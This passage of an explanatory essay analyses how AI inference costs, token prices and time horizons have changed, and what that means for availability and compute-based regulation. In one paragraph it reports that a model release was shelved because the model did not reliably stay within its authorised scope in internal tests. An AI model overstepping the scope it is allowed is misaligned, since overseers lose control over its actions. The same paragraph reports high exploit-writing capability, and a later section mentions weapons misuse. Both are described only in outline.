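Each model costs least per hour of task length at what Ord calls its sweet spot. Doubling the budget more than doubles the time horizon up to that point and less than doubles it beyond. The hourly cost at the sweet spot ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. The models' costs rose steeply on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per attempt. A task less than three times as long therefore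 cost about 25 times as much.

OpenAI's o3 cost more than a human engineer on tasks of an hour and a half, the length at which half its attempts failed. Each attempt cost $525, or $350 an hour. If attempts are independent, each success cost about $1,050, while an engineer would have charged $180 for the same task. Ord warns that METR's prices for OpenAI's models may be several times too high, so the comparison is uncertain.

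Models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord considers this moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best performance is rising, though the sample is small and doesn't directly relate costs to release dates.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) that total spending can rise for two different reasons. An AI may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may be spending more relative to what a person would charge for the same task.

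Suppose a person charges $120 an hour. If a model does a one-hour task for $12 and its successor does a ten-hour task for $120, spending has risen tenfold, but each model still costs a tenth of what the person would charge. Developers could repeat that kind of progress many times without making AI less competitive. If the successor instead cost $60 to do a one-hour task that the first model couldn't do, the cost would rise from 10% to 50% of the human price, leaving little room for another such increase.

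Greenblatt expects each model to handle short tasks at a roughly constant fraction of human cost, and then to need more and more computation for each increase in task length. A better model mainly extends the range of task lengths over which its cost stays proportional to a person's. Spending more can still help beyond that range if results are easy to check. Greenblatt gives the example of using eight times as much computation for tasks twice as long. At that rate, the model's cost relative to a person's quadruples each time task length doubles, so a model that started at 1% of human cost would reach parity on tasks ten times as long.

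Greenblatt suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came from models doing larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost. One likely exception was Olympiad gold-medal mathematics, where advances probably came partly from using far more computation relative to human cost. Greenblatt illustrates this distinction with invented curves, which help readers interpret real data but are not evidence of how the progress happened.

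In the comments, Ord replied that the early part of METR's curves looks even better than proportional, since time horizons there may grow as fast as the fifth power of spending. But newer OpenAI models don't always beat older ones at every budget, and even when they do, sweet spots can become more expensive. Greenblatt then pointed out that METR had given the agents large budgets and calculated what they would have scored if stopped early. An agent that leaves essential work until late, as GPT-5 sometimes does, would therefore look much worse at a small budget than if it had planned for one. Ord agreed that the curves don't show the best possible performance at each price.

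METR would have to run successive models at several budgets to settle the question, telling them the budget in advance and choosing the best set-up for each. If newer models completed longer tasks at the same fraction of human cost, Greenblatt would be right about the source of progress; if they needed a higher fraction, that would support Ord. A reader of the copy that Redwood Research published suggested simply checking whether spending doubles faster than the time horizon. METR's total spending is unsuitable for that check, because METR often continues long after a model's results have stopped improving, to make sure it has found the limit of the model's ability.

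### Token, capability and task prices

The cost of a success is the product of two numbers divided by a third:

price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

Price studies hold different parts of this expression constant, so they can report very different trends for the same market. In the FrontierMath example, the price per token almost tripled, but the number of tokens fell to less than an eighth, so reaching the same accuracy cost less.

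*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the cost of running a model on a whole benchmark changed between April 2024 and November 2025, multiplying token counts by the cheapest providers' prices. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. The estimate for programming was similar but much less certain. Over the same period, the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they got larger and wrote more. These results support both sides of the dispute, since old capabilities became cheaper while the best available performance became more expensive.

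Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of about three a year, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between providers. They also found that roughly half the progress on the science benchmark was associated with higher spending per run. In an earlier analysis, they found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices. Chains of thought consist of output, so they benefit less from falling prices than input does.

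*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a different method to hold capability constant. It estimates each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks, then calculates how the list price per token changes for models of equal capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year. Nearly all the decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price, and half of it came in two months. The price at equal capability showed no clear change from January to July 2026.

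| Study | What it measures | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Token price of the same model | 7% lower |
| Zhu | Token price at constant capability | 40% lower |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed benchmark score | 5 to 10 times lower |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running the leading models on a benchmark | 3 to 18 times higher |
| Epoch AI | Cost of completing tasks | 13 times lower |

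The last estimate dates from September 2026. According to Zhu, the research behind a figure of this size covers the period since 2023 and looks for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget. The average price across all models on sale falls more slowly, because many customers don't use the cheapest option. But even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data became only about 1.6 to 2.3 times cheaper per token each year, depending on capability. Zhu's data cover a shorter, more recent period, and per-token prices don't include any savings from shorter chains.

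Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task and found no clear rise or fall, since every interval included zero. These results are too limited to test the thirteenfold decline. Zhu had token counts from only one date in summer 2026 and had to apply them to earlier months. The data also cover just 14 of the 87 models that offered the lowest costs in the other study.

What customers pay depends on which models they choose. The average price on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, fell from $0.77 per million tokens in January 2025 to $0.14 in late September 2026, according to *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* by Walker, who works for OpenRouter. Many customers have moved routine work to cheap open models, which now account for about 60% of the tokens but 26% of the spending. A lower average price doesn't make a difficult task cheaper if only an expensive model can do it.

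The cost of a very long chain will fall faster if newer models can reach the same result in fewer tokens. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, a success that costs $12,000 today would cost between $1,200 and $2,400 in a year. If the problem still takes 60 million serial tokens and the success rate stays the same, only the price per token can fall. At Zhu's rate of 40% a year, the same success would then cost $7,200.

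## From first demonstration to wide availability

Ruthenis expected solid evidence of boundless scaling to come first, efficient algorithms later, and week-long chains or wide adoption later still. Since January 2025, the order has mostly been different. Products already use methods that run long chains more efficiently, but nobody has publicly shown a useful chain of a billion tokens. Some results were far too expensive when they first appeared, but the best-documented one became affordable within about two years, mainly because newer models needed far fewer tokens to match it.

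### The billion-token milestone

In Kokotajlo's scenario, a model starts to solve a decent share of the medium-difficulty FrontierMath problems at around a billion serial tokens. Real models needed far fewer. Epoch AI describes an o4-mini run of April 2025 that used 43 million output tokens, or about 150,000 per problem if it covered the roughly 290 problems in the three lower tiers. By December, GPT-5.2 reached the same accuracy, roughly 27%, with about 17,000 tokens per problem. These averages include easy problems, so a medium one may well have taken several times as many tokens, but a billion is almost 7,000 times o4-mini's average.

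By September 2026, even FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, was nearly solved. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a Tier 4 score of 97.6% and calls the tier saturated. The score corresponds to 40 of the 41 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a standard attempt ends at one million tokens of input and output combined, and after 660,000 the model must submit an answer in its next message. A chain under these rules can be at most a thousandth as long as the one Kokotajlo imagined. OpenAI's score may come from longer chains than Epoch AI allows, because OpenAI took its models' best scores at any effort setting, in its own research environment or through its public interface, and published no token counts in the announcement.

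The cost of GPT-6 Astra's work on Erdős's conjectures gives a firmer upper limit on token use. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens, so the most expensive success that Adamczewski and Bloom report, at $1,384, used at most 28 million output tokens, including those of any subagents. The cheapest, at $47, used fewer than a million. Although these were open research problems, every success they report used less than 3% of a billion tokens.

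Repeated sampling doesn't explain the progress on FrontierMath either. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, 32 runs of GPT-5 together solved 46% of the problems, including only one that no other model or run had solved. Newer models kept adding solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the lower tiers and 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Scores from before June 2026 aren't strictly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's, because Epoch AI corrected or removed many faulty problems that month.

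Newer models need fewer tokens partly because they do more work before writing anything. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post from September 2026, describes tests in which the model had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems this way, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. It also completed a series of ten lookups, each depending on the one before, without error.

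The researchers estimate that GPT-6 Astra can answer half of the questions that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, up from three minutes for GPT-5.5. This estimate depends heavily on one assumption. GPT-6 Astra got almost everything right on ten of the 37 benchmarks, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of much longer tasks and assumed that it would fail them all. On the short-answer tasks, this lowers the best estimate from two and a half hours to 19 minutes. The gains on individual benchmarks don't depend on this assumption.

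The models therefore passed the milestone, but not in the way Kokotajlo described. Nobody needed a billion-token chain to pass this test, so whether one would be productive remains an open question. Ruthenis would have accepted mathematics as evidence only if a legible sample of the chain showed strategy. OpenAI has published abridged chains of thought for two results on prime numbers, one of which shows that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from the previous bound of 240. Readers can look for strategy in these chains, but the abridgement may have removed the repetitive trial and error that Ruthenis suspected.

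### The $4,560 puzzle

The clearest case of a result appearing long before it was affordable came in December 2024, a month before the forum exchange. OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the model solved 75.7% of 100 private puzzles with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024.

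The larger run used 5.7 billion tokens, or 57 million per puzzle, split among parallel samples that averaged about 56,000 tokens each. Each puzzle took 13.8 minutes, so each sample ran at about 67 tokens per second. At that speed, a single chain of 57 million tokens would have taken about ten days. The run is therefore evidence about the price of parallel sampling, but provides little evidence about long serial chains.

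The price of o3's ARC-AGI result was uncertain for a year. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the cheaper mode had cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, while the price of the expensive mode was undisclosed. The expensive mode used about 172 times as much compute, which suggests a cost of more than $1.1 million for the same puzzles. The estimate later rose, as Sherwood News describes in *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*.

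| Date of the estimate | Basis | Cost per private puzzle with 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Provisional price | About $3,400 |
| March 2025 | Price of o1-pro | About $30,000 |
| December 2025 | Price of o3-pro ($80 per million tokens) | $4,560 |

When Ord criticised the cost of the result, many people told him that it would soon fall. Ord (2025) found in April that the estimated cost had instead risen tenfold, because ARC Prize had replaced one guess about the price with another. The computation hadn't changed, and ARC Prize's later revision removed most of the increase.

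OpenAI never released the o3 preview, so customers could not buy this result. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the version of o3 released in April 2025 solved 41% of the private puzzles at low effort and 53% at medium effort. A comparable score became available in December 2025, a year after the demonstration, with GPT-5.2 Pro. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that this model solved about 90% of puzzles at about $12 each, compared with the earlier cost of roughly $4,500. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle, so the model was still more expensive than a person.

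By September 2026, that was probably no longer true. In the tests without a chain of thought, GPT-6 Astra solved 92% of its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and GPT-5.5 solved 28%. A prompt of a few thousand tokens costs a few cents at GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens. The comparison with o3 is loose because these tests used a short-answer version of the benchmark.

Ruthenis's argument implies a delay like this one, but one that ends when somebody makes the compute-intensive method efficient. For these puzzles, the delay ended instead because newer models could solve them without sampling a thousand chains.

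### Results without a product

Some capabilities are unavailable to customers for reasons that have little to do with price. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's famous unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. About three and a half months later, customers began to get access to GPT-6 Astra, which can resolve some open problems that Bloom chose for comparable importance. It isn't known whether GPT-6 Astra could have found the May result, so the interval is only a rough measure of how far behind the public was.

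In October, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had published 722 mathematics papers written by a model it had not released. This supports Ruthenis if OpenAI held the model back because it was too expensive to serve. But OpenAI may have still been testing the model or preferred to use it internally, in which case the delay is not evidence about the cost of long chains.

Developers have a commercial reason to keep such a model private. In a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post from January 2025, the writer Gwern argues that the main purpose of a model like o1 may be to produce training data for its successor. When the model eventually reaches the right answer, the developer can remove the dead ends from its chain of thought and train the next model on the result. If serving customers costs a thousand times more than usual, the company may do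 better to use its chips to produce this data, and release a successor once the cost has fallen to a hundred times, ten times or less. Outsiders would then never see the earlier, more expensive model.

In the comment, Gwern was partly trying to work out what OpenAI's staff believed, and he warned that the progress might turn out to be a one-time jump. OpenAI did sell o1-pro, which mildly surprised him. The argument is still a useful correction to the assumption in the forum exchange that a company with a working but expensive method would make it public.

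Safety restrictions also delay releases, and cheaper computation would not lift them. Without its production safeguards, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. At launch, the customer version could review and patch code but refused to write even proof-of-concept attacks. OpenAI planned to loosen this restriction in the following weeks through its Daybreak programme for defenders. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

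### Efficient methods came early

Companies have been reducing the compute and memory that long contexts require without waiting for proof that very long reasoning works, because they need the savings for agents that read large amounts of code and documents. The same savings let a model write a longer chain of thought. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a cache 437 times smaller per token than that of DeepSeek's first model.

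These methods also spread quickly. DeepSeek published the weights of V4.1-Flash and a description of its design, so other providers could run the model immediately and other developers could copy its methods. Some Qwen and GLM models already use sparse attention too. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in overall capability, though a particular method can spread faster or slower.

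On the day it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental way to manage long sessions in Codex, its coding agent. When the context window fills up, the model can keep notes instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary. It can also search earlier windows for details missing from the notes, such as a test result, which reduces the risk of permanently losing something important in a reset. Customers could turn the feature on at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks.

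The order that Ruthenis expected could still occur. A future training method might make billion-token chains productive, but only if the model can use every earlier token exactly. Sparse selection and notes would then help little, and the developer would again face the quadratic costs of full attention. So far, no public result suggests that useful reasoning needs exact use of every earlier token.

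### Chips, memory and waiting

Even a chain that is affordable at list price may not be widely available. The developers of V4.1-Flash name the computation needed to read prompts, storage capacity and data-transfer bandwidth as the main obstacles to cheaper deployment. High-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor, limits how many caches a chip can hold, and solid-state drives limit how many the provider can keep for later. Memory chips have been in short supply since late 2025, largely because AI data centres buy so many. Such a shortage raises prices and limits how many customers a provider can serve, but a developer can still reserve enough machines for a few very long chains of its own.

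Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that after training a model, a company can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. If each task takes a hundred times as much computation as usual, the company can do only 1% as many tasks at once. For long chains with full attention, memory can limit the number of tasks even more. The server that holds 381 short conversations with Llama 3 70B has room for only one chain of a million tokens. Smaller caches therefore increase availability more than their effect on the price suggests.

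Waiting time falls much more slowly than price. At GPT-6 Astra's list price, a billion output tokens cost $50,000, and at 79 tokens per second they take 147 days. OpenAI's fast mode is up to twice as fast at twice the price, so a customer could pay $100,000 to cut the wait to as little as 73 days. If prices fell tenfold in a year, the standard run would cost $5,000 but still take 147 days unless the speed also improved. Many customers might accept the price of a billion-token chain years before they accept the wait.

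### How long high prices last

If a result initially costs F times what customers will pay, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, it becomes affordable after

ln(F) / ln(r)

years. The table uses Epoch AI's rough range of five to ten for r. The last column uses Zhu's slower estimate from the previous section, a 40% yearly fall in the price per token at constant capability.

| Initial cost compared with what customers will pay | Cost falls tenfold a year | Cost falls fivefold a year | Cost falls 40% a year |
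|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 year | 1.4 years | 4.5 years |
| 100 times | 2 years | 2.9 years | 9 years |
| 1,000 times | 3 years | 4.3 years | 13.5 years |

The faster rates apply if later models find the same answer in fewer tokens, as happened on FrontierMath. If the problem requires a billion serial tokens, the slowest rate is the better guide. A billion-token job that costs $50,000 and is worth $5,000 to the customer would become affordable in 1 to 1.4 years at the faster rates and in four and a half years at the slowest.

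The o3 result can serve as a check on these rates. Each puzzle cost $4,560, about 900 times the $5 that a person would charge, so the faster rates predict a delay of 3 to 4.2 years. The cost actually fell almost 400-fold in the first year and was probably below the human price within 21 months. But developers had strong reasons to train for ARC-AGI-1 because it was a prominent benchmark, and OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of its public training puzzles. Ordinary work that isn't used as a benchmark may get cheaper more slowly.

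Several things could make the estimates in the table wrong. Prices may fall more slowly if capable agents can't be made much smaller, or if memory stays scarce. A provider may keep its savings as profit. The formula also assumes that a later model can do the job and that some company will sell it. When a developer withholds a capability for security reasons, the delay doesn't depend on F or r.

Forecasts of when AI will do week-long tasks refer to the time a person would take, which need not correspond to any particular chain length. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that if the trend holds, AI systems could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks. Ord expects progress on this measure to slow appreciably from 2027 onwards. GPT-6 Astra can apparently do some tasks that take a person 20 minutes without writing any reasoning, while one of its runs on an Erdős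 conjecture took 84 hours. A model could do a month of human work in an afternoon, with a chain of a few million tokens, or need several weeks for a proof that a mathematician could have found in a day.

### What outsiders can see

An expensive first demonstration could give the public a useful warning. Ord argues that the first human-level AI systems may cost more than human workers for a time, which could let policymakers see demonstrations and safety researchers study the systems before they transform the economy. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* similarly argues that if each task costs about $3,000, as it did for o3, it is much less plausible that a company could train the first human-level AI and immediately run several hundred million copies of it on the same chips.

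This benefit depends on the company showing its results. ARC Prize tested the o3 preview itself and published the scores, token counts and failures. With AI mathematics, outsiders have often learned about the successes but not the number of attempts or the cost, so they can't tell whether a model finds such proofs routinely for $200 or occasionally for $1 million. Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark partly to provide this missing information, but they can test only the models that companies let them use.

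Companies may also use the extra computation inside training, where it is harder to see. Ord describes a cycle in which a developer lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeats. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go this way. After 40 days of training, its final network played at a professional level even without searching ahead. Nobody knows whether the cycle would work as well for language models, and Ord notes that it may soon reach a plateau. If it does work, a laboratory could greatly improve its best model before anyone outside notices. Ord therefore suggests requiring companies to disclose their systems' current capabilities and their near-term plans for improving them.

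### Rules based on computation

Some laws single out powerful models by how much computation was used to train them. According to Ord, the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and California's law one of 10²⁶. Longer chains of thought weaken these rules, because a model below the threshold can use one to match a larger model. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times as much computation as usual to answer a question.

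In that example, each tenfold increase in computation for answering has the same effect as about 5.6 times as much pre-training. This is near the middle of the range of about three to ten times in the evidence Ord cites. Over four tenfold increases, that range becomes 81 to 10,000 times. At the low end, the small model would perform like one trained with about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but just below the Californian one. Gains also often level off after a few tenfold increases, so a model may never reach that level however much computation its user adds.

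High costs limit this loophole at first, because a user who has to pay 10,000 times the normal price will do so for only a few very valuable tasks. This protects against most misuse, and it also makes stolen or openly published weights less useful to anyone without many chips. But some dangerous projects need only a few good answers, such as Ord's example of information for building chemical or biological weapons. A rule based on the assumption that nobody will pay for very long reasoning fails in these cases first. At the faster rates in the table, even a 10,000-fold increase in cost would disappear in four to six years.

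Regulators could test what a model can do with a large budget, instead of relying only on training computation. Ord notes that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act already requires developers to take the computation used for answering into account. But a regulator testing with a $300 budget would have missed three of the five Erdős conjectures that GPT-6 Astra eventually resolved, and testing billion-token chains would take months. Ord wants to keep the thresholds on training computation, because the models trained with the most computation also benefit from longer chains and will probably remain the most capable.

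The delay is arguably too short to matter much. If a result becomes ten times cheaper within about a year and open models follow a few months behind the best closed ones, the period when only a few laboratories can afford a capability may be shorter than the time it takes to pass a law. A government would then do better to prepare for wide availability as soon as it sees the first demonstration.

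But a few months can matter when progress is fast. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to predict that models working without a chain of thought would pass seven minutes on their measure by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, they estimated that GPT-6 Astra was already at 15 to 40 minutes. Even if that estimate is twice the true value, a forecast based on the best public models from the spring would have been off by more than a year.
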